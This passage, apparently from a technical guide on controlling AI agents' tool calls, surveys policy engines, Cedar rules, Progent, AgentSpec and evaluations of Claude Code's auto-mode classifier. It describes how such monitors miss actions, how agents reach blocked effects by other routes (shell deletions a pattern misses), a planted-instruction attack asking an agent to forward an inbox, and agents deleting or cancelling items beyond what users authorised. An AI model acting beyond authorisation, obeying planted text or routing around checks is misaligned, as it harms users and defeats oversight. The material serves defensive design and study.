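Some agents, such as Microsoft Copilot, run entirely on a vendor's computers, so the customer can't install a hook, a gateway or a kernel monitor. For these agents, AARM has the vendor call the customer's policy service before each tool runs and wait for the answer. The customer has to trust that the vendor does this for every tool. If the vendor doesn't support such calls, the customer can check actions only in its own services.

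### Three routes to one calendar entry

Complete mediation requires a check on every route to a protected effect. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in systems where several agents share the same data. Suppose a policy forbids copying phone numbers from a contact list into a calendar. An agent could type a number into the calendar app on the screen, call the calendar's programming interface, or run a tool call written by a planning model. A filter on only one of these routes leaves the other two open.

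If all three routes had separate filters, and one agent looked up the number through an interface while another typed it on the screen, each filter would observe only one of the two actions. OpenAgentFlow intercepts the action on each route and converts it into a common record with nine fields, including the agent, the route, the target and the content. A single enforcement point compares this record with the policy and with values it observed earlier in the session. If it allows the action, the original call continues in its own format. Supporting another route requires a new interception hook and a converter, but usually no new rules.

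Checking actions at one shared point also makes the policy easier to change. When Chen and colleagues added six new rules to OpenAgentFlow after deployment, all six took effect without changes to the agents. Across a wider set of 30 cases, 27 came out as intended. The three errors came from imprecise matching, such as treating a short number as part of a stored phone number.

In a test of 300 prepared actions, OpenAgentFlow blocked 95.35% of the harmful ones and 7.81% of the harmless ones. All the wrongly blocked actions contained values that only looked sensitive, such as order numbers. The test sent every action directly to the enforcement point, so it measured how accurate the rules were, not whether the enforcement point covers every route an agent could use. AgentSpec, an existing rule-based monitor, did almost as well when given the history of each case: 93% of its decisions were correct,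 compared with 94% for OpenAgentFlow.

A smaller test with an emulated Android phone comes closer to testing coverage. It had 60 tasks that agents did on the screen and 40 that used interfaces or calls planned by a model. OpenAgentFlow blocked 82.5% of the harmful actions and 3.45% of the harmless ones. These rates exclude two runs that left no usable record. A missing record could mean that the agent never acted or that an action reached the phone without being checked, so a builder who runs a test like this should investigate each one.

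Chen and colleagues' guarantee covers only routes with an interception hook. Even a service's own safeguards can miss a route, as Railway's undo period once did. A builder can look for such gaps by listing every program, account and person that can cause a given effect.

### What AARM requires in any position

To call a system AARM-compliant, its maker must meet six requirements:

- The system intercepts each action before it runs and can block it.
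- It keeps a record of the session and makes it available to the policy.
- It evaluates the action against both the policy and the user's intent.
- It can allow, deny or modify an action, send it to a person for approval, or defer it until more information arrives.
- It signs a receipt for every action, so that anyone can detect later changes to the record.
- It links the action to the user, the service account, the agent and the session.

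Each requirement has a test. For the first, the tester writes a rule that denies an action, submits a matching action, and confirms that the action did not run and that the system recorded the denial. The test is worth repeating for every route by which an agent could produce the same effect, since a pass on one route does not show that the others are blocked.

Errico also recommends, but does not require, that the system measure how far the agent has drifted from the original request, export its records to other security tools, and issue a narrow, short-lived credential for each action. Because these credentials are optional, a compliant system can approve a call that then runs with a broad, permanent key. A builder who wants execution-bound enforcement has to require it separately.

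### When the check itself fails

A check can crash, time out or lack the data a rule needs. In these cases, a system that fails open lets the action run, and one that fails closed refuses it. Failing open keeps the agent working, but it removes the protection when the action's safety is unknown.

AARM is inconsistent about failing open. Its first requirement prohibits any mode that fails open and skips the policy, yet its description of framework hooks lets the builder choose between failing open and failing closed, and only recommends the latter. For vendors' hooks, failing closed need only be available as an option. A builder who buys an "AARM-compliant" product should therefore test what happens when the policy service is switched off.

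A missing configuration, like a crash, can leave an agent's actions unchecked. According to Microsoft, the Agent Governance Toolkit denies an action if evaluation fails with an error, but allows every action if no policy has been loaded. The dashboard can then show the agent as "governed" although no rule applies to it. A strict mode avoids this by denying anything that no rule permits. AgentCore has a mode, described in AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, that records what the policy would have decided without enforcing it. This helps find faulty rules before they block real work, but the policy does not protect an agent left in that mode.

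Failing closed also has a drawback, because a broken check stops all the agent's work. For the cost-cutting agent, this means paying for some idle servers a little longer. For an agent that restores failed services, it could prolong an outage. While the check is down, a builder could let the agent keep reading harmless data but refuse any action that changes a system. This would break AARM's first requirement, but no changes would run unchecked.

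### Can a guardrail refuse an action?

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, argues that most existing controls can't refuse an action. The Faramesh system requires a decision on each action before an agent's tools can carry it out. It first rewrites the proposed action in a standard form, so that "deploy payments to prod" and "release payments to production" become the same action. It then evaluates the action against the policy and the state of the system, and returns permit, defer or deny. Only permitted actions may run. If the evaluation fails or times out, the system returns deny or defer, as it did in all 200 of Fatmi's tests of such failures.

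Fatmi contrasts this with guardrails, which the paper defines as filters on a model's inputs or outputs. Fatmi argues that these filters, like instructions in a prompt, can make a harmful proposal less likely but can't refuse one that gets through. Fatmi also argues that agent frameworks, including LangGraph, coordinate the agent's reasoning, so refusal at the moment of execution is "structurally impossible" for them.

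The argument is correct for some of the checks described above, but not for filters placed directly before execution. OpenAI's input guardrails can report a problem after a tool has run, and its output guardrails examine only the final answer. But its tool guardrails can skip a call. In LangGraph, a wrapper documented by LangChain receives the tool call and the function that would run it, and the builder's code determines whether that function runs. FORGE, the filter tested by Palumbo and colleagues, also blocked fully formed calls before they ran. A product described as a "guardrail" therefore may or may not be able to stop an action.

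A narrower version of Fatmi's objection still holds. A hook can refuse the calls that pass through it, but it can't prevent another program from making the same change. Fatmi partly concedes that hooks can refuse calls, giving checks inside tools or protocols partial marks in a comparison for resisting bypass and for failing closed. Faramesh addresses changes made by other programs by having the component that runs the tool reject any action without a signed approval.

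The evidence for this protection is less clear than the paper suggests. Fatmi tried several kinds of bypass, at least 10,000 times each, and reports that none succeeded. But the paper also gives a coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, which, taken literally, means that about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid approval. Fatmi attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test itself introduced.

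More importantly, the test used a tool runner built to require an approval, and Faramesh assumes that real systems will do the same. AWS doesn't require one, so the builder has to keep the key where only the checked route can use it, for example on the gateway's side. An agent that finds another route then lacks the authority to make the change.

### How much time a check adds

The available measurements cover different parts of the work, so they show the order of magnitude better than they rank the products.

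| Check | Test set-up | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAgentFlow, explicit rules | 128 prepared actions | 99% within 0.10 ms |
| OpenAgentFlow, matching content against earlier data | 172 prepared actions | 99% within 0.47 ms |
| Faramesh, standard form, decision and record | One Apple M1 computer, 256 policies, 64 KB of state data | Median 2.24 ms, 95% within 9.61 ms |
| Microsoft's toolkit, policy evaluation alone | Microsoft's own benchmark | Under 0.1 ms |
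| Microsoft's toolkit, messages between agents on a network | Microsoft's typical range | 5 to 50 ms |
| VeriSafe, adapted to use GPT-4o for each action | 500 prepared actions | Average 1,206 ms |

Microsoft's two figures show why a builder should check what a benchmark includes. The policy engine takes almost no time, but agents on different machines also have to verify signatures and wait for the network. Faramesh's figure is higher than the bare engine's partly because it includes writing the decision to a permanent record.

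Errico notes that agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute. An agent that makes 300 calls a minute, one after another, takes 200 ms for each. Adding a 10 ms check to each call would slow it by about 5%, but waiting 1.2 seconds for a language model to check each call would limit it to fewer than 50 calls a minute. Fixed rules are therefore fast enough to run on every action in most systems, and the slower language model check is better reserved for actions that rules can't settle.

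OpenAgentFlow applies this division of labour. Explicit rules and a small language model examine each action first, and a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, decides the risky or unclear ones. Chen and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo-Traj, a benchmark of 1,220 pending tool calls, of which 352 are unsafe. OpenAgentFlow sent 502 calls to the larger model, and 97.62% of all its decisions were correct. When the larger model alone judged every call, 91.48% of decisions were correct, and it wrongly interfered with 11.41% of the safe calls, compared with 1.96% for OpenAgentFlow. Of the 12 unsafe calls that OpenAgentFlow let through, five never reached the larger model, so the rules for choosing which calls to pass on also affect the miss rate.

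## Writing rules for what the agent may do

A check that covers every way an agent can cause an effect still makes wrong decisions if its rules are wrong. A rule can be as simple as a list of tools, or it can depend on the amount, the recipient and the time of day. More detailed rules can separate harmful calls from harmless ones more precisely, but they are also easier to get wrong.

### From tool lists to conditions

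The simplest rule lists the tools an agent may call. It is easy to write and leaves little room for error. But Kaptein and colleagues point out that what a list permits doesn't depend on earlier actions, so an agent that may read the customer database and send email can leak the data. The same rule also applies to every call to a tool, so the cost-cutting agent could be allowed to stop either any server or none.

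A text pattern matches the wording of a command. Suppose a builder wants to stop an agent from deleting files on a Linux machine, where the usual command is `rm`. One pattern could block any command containing the letters "rm", and a narrower one could block only commands where "rm" is a separate word.

| Command | What it does | "rm" anywhere | "rm" as a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -r reports` | Deletes a folder | Blocked | Blocked |
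| `find reports -delete` | Deletes a folder | Missed | Missed |
| `python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('reports')"` | Deletes a folder | Blocked | Missed |
| `npm run format` | Tidies the layout of code | Wrongly blocked | Allowed |
| `grep -w rm notes.txt` | Searches a file for a word | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly blocked |

The stricter pattern fixes one false block but lets another deletion through. The builder could add patterns for these five commands, but an agent can also run a script whose contents the filter never reads. The PocketOS agent deleted its volume with `curl`, which few people would put on a list of deletion commands.

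Patterns work better on a field with a fixed format, such as an email address, but they have to match the whole address. A pattern that only looks for "@company.com" also accepts "eve@company.com.example.net".

A condition on arguments compares a named field of the tool call with a value, so a rule can require a refund to be at most $100. This works only if the tool has such fields, and a shell tool has only one field, the text of the command. Replacing general tools with specific ones can therefore help even before anyone writes a rule. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) cites a test with an agent that handles medical records. The agent broke a safety rule in 39% of runs when it sent raw web requests, and in 23% when it had a specific tool for each kind of request.

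The most flexible rules combine a trigger, a condition and a response. The response can be something other than a refusal, such as asking a person.

### A refund rule in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language developed at Amazon, and the AgentCore gateway uses it. Developers write their rules in Cedar instead of scattering them through the application's code, and Cedar's engine decides each request, as *Cedar* (2024) explains. A request has four parts:

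- The principal is whoever is acting, here the agent.
- The action is the operation, such as issuing a refund.
- The resource is the thing it affects, such as an order.
- The context holds other facts about the request, such as the amount.

A separate file, the schema, defines which fields exist. Cedar's validator checks the rules against the schema, so it detects a misspelled field name before the rules take effect.

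Suppose a company lets its support agent refund up to $100, but never on an order under fraud review:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
) when { context.amount <= 100 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
) when { resource.underReview };
```

The part in round brackets determines which requests a rule covers, and the part after `when` adds a condition. Cedar permits a request if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.

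| Request | Does the permit apply? | Does the forbid apply? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 on an ordinary order | Yes | No | Permitted |
| $250 on an ordinary order | No | No | Denied, because no rule permits it |
| $40 on an order under review | Yes | Yes | Denied, because a forbid overrides a permit |

The company's own order system has to supply `underReview`. If the agent supplied it, the agent could get around the rule by setting it to false.

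According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation. Ignoring a `permit` rule is safe because it only removes a permission. But if an order under review has no `underReview` field, the engine ignores the `forbid` rule and the $40 refund goes through. The builder should make the field mandatory in the schema and reject requests that don't conform to the schema.

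Cedar also doesn't store earlier requests, so to enforce a daily limit, the application has to put the running total in the context. This gets harder when several agents issue refunds at once.

Other policy languages could express the same rule. *From Intent to Execution Grant* describes Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine, as suited to any kind of structured input and able to return more than yes or no. Cedar is deliberately more limited so that software can analyse its rules exactly.

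### AgentSpec

AgentSpec, the monitor that Chen and colleagues compared with OpenAgentFlow, uses rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. With AgentSpec, the company could send large refunds to a person instead of refusing them:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger IssueRefund
check amount_above_100
enforce user_inspection
end
```

In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule's trigger can be a planned action, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of the task. Each condition after `check` is a short program that returns true or false, and the rule fires only if all of them return true. There are four possible responses: stop the agent, ask the user, run a prescribed action, or have the model reconsider.

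AgentSpec allows any action that matches no rule, whereas Cedar denies it by default. AgentSpec therefore protects only against dangers that somebody foresaw. A rule's condition can also be as crude as a text pattern. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the check for destructive commands looks for `rm`.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. The first writes and runs Python code, and they gave it 750 risky instructions of 25 types, such as copying sensitive files. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. For two of the types, the rules flagged none of the agent's 58 programs because none contained the requested flaw. Without those programs, the rules flagged 91%. They inspected the flagged programs and judged 17% harmless.

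The second agent controls a robot and was tested on ten categories of dangerous tasks, such as pouring water on a laptop. Without AgentSpec, it completed up to 79% of the tasks in a category. With AgentSpec, it completed none in any category. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto things on a list of what may get wet, covered 96 dangerous cases. Because the rule lists what is allowed, its author didn't have to anticipate every object that liquid could damage.

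The third agent drives a car in eight scenarios that had led to collisions, traffic violations or unfinished journeys. With rules adapted from earlier work on the same scenarios, it passed in every run.

AgentSpec added little delay. It took 1.42 ms to load a rule and 1 to 3 ms to evaluate the conditions, while an average run lasted 25.4 seconds for the code agent and 9.82 seconds for the robot. These figures exclude the time spent waiting for a person or a model to respond, which is longer.

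A company writing new rules would probably get weaker safety results, because Wang and colleagues wrote theirs for the types of risk in the test, while a company has to guess which risks its agent will meet.

### Progent

Another difficulty is that the right permissions depend on the task. An agent summarising email has no reason to send any, but the same agent may need to send one an hour later. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a new policy for each task, and ordinary software enforces it.

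A Progent rule allows or forbids calls to a tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, and includes a fallback for blocked calls. The fallback can end the run, ask the user, or return an explanation so that the agent can try something else. As in Cedar, rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the updates with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

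1. From the request alone, the model writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes to allow reading email and posting to Slack.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient.
4. One of the messages contains planted text that tells the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker. The model may fall for it and propose to allow sending email.

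Progent has to treat the third update differently from the second and fourth, which add permissions. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver searches for a call that the new policy allows but the old one doesn't. If there is none, Progent applies the update automatically. Otherwise, the update needs approval from a person, who can approve the second update and reject the fourth.

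The main test used AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent. With a simpler defence that only selected a list of tools for each AgentDojo task, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks than with Progent, which supports the case for conditions on tool arguments. When the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which already resisted most attacks, Progent reduced the share that succeeded from 6.8% to 0.5%.

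Shi and colleagues don't report how much delay Progent adds. Checking a call against the rules should be fast, but a model must also write a policy for each task and often update it.

The 1.0% result reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies, not the solver's guarantee, because the test simulated a careless user by automatically approving every update, including those that added permissions. The first policy without updates reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. With a careful person reviewing the first policy and every added permission, no attack succeeded. Such review might be practical, since only 6% of updates on AgentDojo added permissions.

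*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted text could lead the update mechanism to relax its own limits. Requiring approval prevents this only if the approver notices the attack. Progent also can't stop attacks that stay within the agent's permissions, such as planted text that changes what the agent writes in its Slack summary.

A company can add fixed rules that apply to every task. Progent evaluates them first, and a task's policy can't permit what they forbid. But if a fixed rule allows a call, Progent doesn't check the task's policy, so it's better to keep broad permissions out of the fixed rules.

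### Who should write the rules

People who know the business can write rules by hand, but this takes time and the rules rarely cover everything. Earlier researchers turned 23 of the 88 rules in the medical records agent's written policy into code. Mondl and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro translate the same policy into Cedar. Software checked each draft for errors and contradictions, and a second model judged whether the draft matched the written policy. Mondl's team also added rules that another model had copied from the code of the agent's tools.

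They then applied the Cedar rules to recordings of the agent's runs. In the version with specific tools, the agent had broken at least one of the 23 hand-coded rules in 23% of runs on ordinary tasks, and the Cedar rules would have blocked 57.7% of all runs on those tasks. Mondl and colleagues attribute the difference to better coverage of the policy. But the Cedar rules would have blocked 79 of the 84 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, almost as many as a ban on all changes. The blocks may be correct, since the policy requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before each change. The test doesn't show whether an agent could still do its job under these rules, and Mondl and colleagues warn that developers switch off protections that are too strict.

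**Drafting by a model.** In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) gave models 375 written requirements, each with a list of fields, and asked them to write Cedar policies. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 97.87% of cases, but only 33.60% of its policies passed every check of what the policy had to allow and deny. Claude Opus 5 always wrote valid Cedar, but only 30.67% of its policies passed every check. Another model helped generate the checks, so faulty checks may account for some of the failures.

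One requirement in Zhou and colleagues' data places two limits on payments by finance managers. Payments must be made during business hours, and the invoice must be approved, although managers on the company network may skip the approval. A natural draft has one rule that permits payments for approved invoices during business hours, and another that permits payments from the company network. These rules let a manager on the company network make a payment at 10 p.m., because the second rule omits the limit on hours. The correct condition is "business hours, and either an approved invoice or the company network".

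Specific feedback improves the drafts. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on correct policies, and it got 42.93% right. When they showed it which checks had failed, with examples of wrongly handled requests, and let it try again, it reached 64.00%. Telling it only that the policy was wrong added 2 points. Training on one organisation's rules helped more. After 1,024 examples from a simulated company, the model solved 243 of 256 new cases from the same company.

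*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback from a solver to help a model draft a policy. It first splits the requirements into short conditions, and a person or a model approves each one. From these it calculates which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. A model then writes the policy, the solver returns a concrete example of each failure, and the model revises the policy until every check passes. In a test on 200 requirements with known correct policies, GPT-6-Luna wrote a policy that permitted exactly the right requests in 66.0% of cases on its own and in 89.0% with AutoCedar.

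Builders can also derive rules from an agent's normal runs. For *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) recorded 60 harmless runs each of a research assistant and an IT support agent. Their software groups similar tool inputs and turns each group into a text pattern. It also learns the usual order of tools, input lengths and hours of use, and it blocks anything outside these limits.

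In a test with 80 harmless and 20 harmful or misleading runs, AgentGuardian missed 2 of the 20 and wrongly blocked 8 of the 80. With so few harmful runs, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. Some of those 20 runs were also easy to recognise, such as one with a malformed email address. Half of the false blocks involved unusually long inputs or processing times, and the rest involved sequences of steps absent from the recorded runs.

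Learned rules can also be much looser than they appear. With only 10 recorded runs, the patterns accepted almost any text. Even with more data, one pattern was looser than described. Abaev and colleagues say it limits the agent to text files in two folders, but its third alternative accepts any path that ends in ".txt" and contains no spaces. The method assumes that nothing harmful happens during the recording, because the software would learn any harmful behavior as normal.

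Two of the projects compared hand-written rules with rules written by a model. On ASB, hand-written Progent rules stopped every attack, while GPT-4o's let 3.9% through. In the driving test, hand-written AgentSpec rules worked in all eight scenarios, while rules written by OpenAI's o1, an older model, worked in five. In both cases, the people who wrote the rules knew which tests they were writing them for.

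The o1 rules were often too narrow or too broad. Some protected only the files named in the examples, and one banned the robot from pouring anything, even water for a houseplant. It is unclear how many dangerous robot tasks the rules missed, because Wang and colleagues give 95.56% both as the share of these tasks the rules stopped and as their precision, the share of blocks that were correct. If it is the share stopped, the rules missed about 4% of the dangerous tasks, but the reported recall of 70.96% would mean they missed 29%.

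| Who wrote the rules | Test | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| People, for AgentSpec | Robot tasks | No dangerous task completed; success on safe tasks down 4.4 points |
| o1, for AgentSpec | Robot tasks | 4% or 29% of dangerous tasks missed |
| People, for Progent | ASB attacks | None succeeded |
| GPT-4o, for Progent | ASB attacks | 3.9% succeeded |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 375 requirements | 66% of policies failed a check |
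| GPT-6-Luna, one attempt | 200 requirements | 34% of policies wrong |
| GPT-6-Luna with AutoCedar | The same 200 | 11% wrong or unfinished |
| AgentGuardian, from recorded runs | 100 runs | 10% of harmful runs missed, 10% of harmless runs blocked |

The rows measure different things. A policy counts as wrong if it mishandles even one possible request, so a 34% error rate for policies does not mean that 34% of an agent's calls would be decided wrongly. For a builder, the most useful comparison is between the two GPT-6-Luna rows, because only the method changed. That comparison favours having a model draft the rules and a solver check them against conditions that someone has approved.

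### What automatic analysis can prove

Tests try a limited number of requests. A solver can cover every possible request, because Cedar's rules translate exactly into logical formulas. It can prove several useful properties of a rule set:

- A new version permits nothing that the old version denied.
- Two versions permit exactly the same requests, so tidying up the rules changed nothing.
- A rule can apply to at least one request, so its conditions do not contradict each other.
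- No request of a certain kind can get through, such as a payment outside business hours.

If a property doesn't hold, the solver can produce a request that violates it. For the refund rules above, a builder could check whether every permitted refund is between $1 and $100. The solver might return a refund of −$500, because the rule sets only an upper limit. Depending on the payment system, this could charge the customer. Adding `context.amount > 0` to the condition fixes this, but the solver finds the mistake only if someone checks the lower limit.

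Conflicting requirements need a separate check because Cedar doesn't report them as errors. If one department wants to permit a refund and another wants to forbid it, the `forbid` rule wins. AutoCedar looks for such conflicts before it writes the policy. It checks whether all the conditions for a permitted case can be true together and, if they can't, identifies a smallest set of conditions that conflict.

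No solver can prove that the rules match what the organisation wanted. AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 policies. All 197 passed their own checks, but 19 were wrong because their checks were wrong. In 17 of those 19, the checks required the policy to permit something that the correct policy denies. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested whether human reviewers would catch more of these mistakes than a model does.

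In their example of such a mistake, a musician wants to let the members of her band download her new album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", the rule lets members of every band download it. The rule is valid, free of contradictions and passes every check that uses the same schema, so someone has to notice that the schema doesn't record which band a person belongs to.

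The person responsible for refunds may not know how to read Cedar, but can decide whether the agent should refund $40 on an order under review. Before writing the rules, a builder can collect such decisions, including some for cases just above and below each limit, and then run them as tests after every change. When the solver finds an unexpected request, the same person can decide whether to permit it, and the builder can add that decision to the tests.

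## Having a model or a person judge each action

A fixed rule works when the facts that settle a case are in the tool call or a database, but sometimes the deciding fact is what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent searched the shared server for branches (parallel versions of the project's code) that matched a pattern and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A rule against deleting shared branches would have prevented this, but it would also stop a user who had asked for exactly that.

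To settle such cases, a person or a second language model has to compare the action with the request. Either can act as a runtime filter or as the approval step in an execution-bound design.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

The most thoroughly tested model judge is auto mode, a setting of Claude Code. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 and made it the default on most individual and team plans in August. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order in which Claude Code handles an action:

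1. Claude Code applies the user's fixed rules, which can deny the action, allow it or require a prompt. In auto mode it suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. Read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder run without further checks. Edits to certain protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, are an exception.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block the action.

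Anthropic exempts ordinary edits because checking each one would slow down routine coding, and because users can review edits later through version control.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single token, yes or no. If it clears the action, the action runs. Otherwise the model gets the same input again, with an instruction to reason before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the extra computation of the second.

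The classifier applies rules written in ordinary prose, and companies can add their own. Anthropic divides the prohibitions into hard rules, which block an action whatever the user wants, and soft rules, which block it unless a listed exception applies or the user has described the exact action. For example, a user who writes "force-push this branch" has authorised overwriting the branch's history on the server, but a user who writes "clean up the repo" has not.

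The model reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Claude Code withholds the agent's own explanations, because an agent could argue persuasively for a bad action. It also withholds the results of tool calls, because a web page or file might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included both, the model did worse on a test of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

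If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, a classifier without query results can't determine whether the agent found the identifier in a query or made it up.

After a block, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user about the action. When no user is present, Claude Code ended the run as of March, but according to the current documentation it refuses the action and lets the agent continue. A builder who wants repeated blocks to stop an unattended agent therefore has to arrange that separately. If the classifier gives no usable answer, Claude Code refuses the action.

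A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block matching actions. The classifier rereads the limit from the conversation each time, so the limit may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed "deny" rule for any limit that must hold.

### What the March tests measured

Anthropic published a false-block rate (the share of harmless actions that the check stops) and two miss rates (the share of harmful actions that it lets through) from three tests at launch.

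| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is about nine missed actions out of only 52, so the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any harm that nobody noticed.

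In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

To see what these rates mean in practice, suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are harmful. With both stages, the expected errors are:

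- Wrongly blocked: 9,990 × 0.4% ≈ 40 harmless calls.
- Missed: 10 × 17% = 1.7 harmful calls, or between 0.9 and 3 given the uncertainty.

The classifier would block about 48 calls, only about 8 of them correctly. Most blocks would be mistakes, despite the very low false-block rate, because harmful calls are so rare. The first stage alone would miss 0.7 harmful calls but block 849 harmless ones. Dropping the second stage would therefore stop about one more harmful call but add some 800 false blocks. That could be worthwhile for an agent that can delete customer data, but hardly for one that edits documentation.

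### Why an independent test found 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Many requests were vague about which items the user meant. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items outside the user's authority. Claude Code's auto mode let through 115 of those (a miss rate of 81.0%, with a margin of error from 74% to 87%). A model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

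Part of the gap between 81% and 17% arises because Anthropic measured the classifier, while Ji and colleagues measured auto mode as a whole. In their test, 93 of the actions were file edits that skip the classifier, and 51 of these were unauthorised. The exemption depends on someone being able to review an edit before it does damage, which isn't possible in a folder whose files directly control a live system. Among the 160 actions that the classifier examined, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the others. The exempt edits therefore account for about 11 points of the 64-point gap.

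The choice of scenarios explains much of the remaining difference. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. In some requests, the user asked the agent to deal with "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, and the answer key permitted only the user's own jobs, although the request didn't say so. Ji and colleagues say their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from accidental overreach in everyday work.

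Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested how much the missing information matters. In November they ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84 and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35. Of all 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in earlier tool results.

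Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request. For example, one said that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to Alex and to the login component. They ran each checker on the recorded actions again, with and without the added sentence.

| Checker | Missed, original request | Missed, with added sentence | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, with added sentence |
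|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's 67% differs from the earlier 13 of 24 because the classifier doesn't always give the same answer twice.

The sentence also improved the agents' behaviour. When they repeated the whole tasks with it, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. A clear request may therefore prevent more harm than a better judge. But Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, which made them complete and correct, whereas a real user may forget a restriction.

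Stronger models did not reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to reduce Claude Code's misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but it had refused every second-stage question, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134, so anyone comparing judges should look at both error rates.

Codex made a different kind of mistake. It rates how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is, then weighs the two ratings. Even with the added sentence, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. Anyone building a similar judge can avoid this by having it block every action that lacks authorisation, whatever the risk.

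### How people compare with the classifier

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human review. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

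| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

If these testers had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, they would have stopped only 6 more commands.

The study has several limits. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so their own code was never at risk. The commands were clearly dangerous, and the classifier did much worse on ambiguous ones in tests by Ji and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. Anthropic gives no false-block rates for this comparison, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic, which sells the product, commissioned the study.

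The testers saw the dangerous command among many routine prompts. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence against asking a person about every command, but weak evidence of how well an engineer reviews a single important change.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do riskier work.

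### Asking people less often and showing them more

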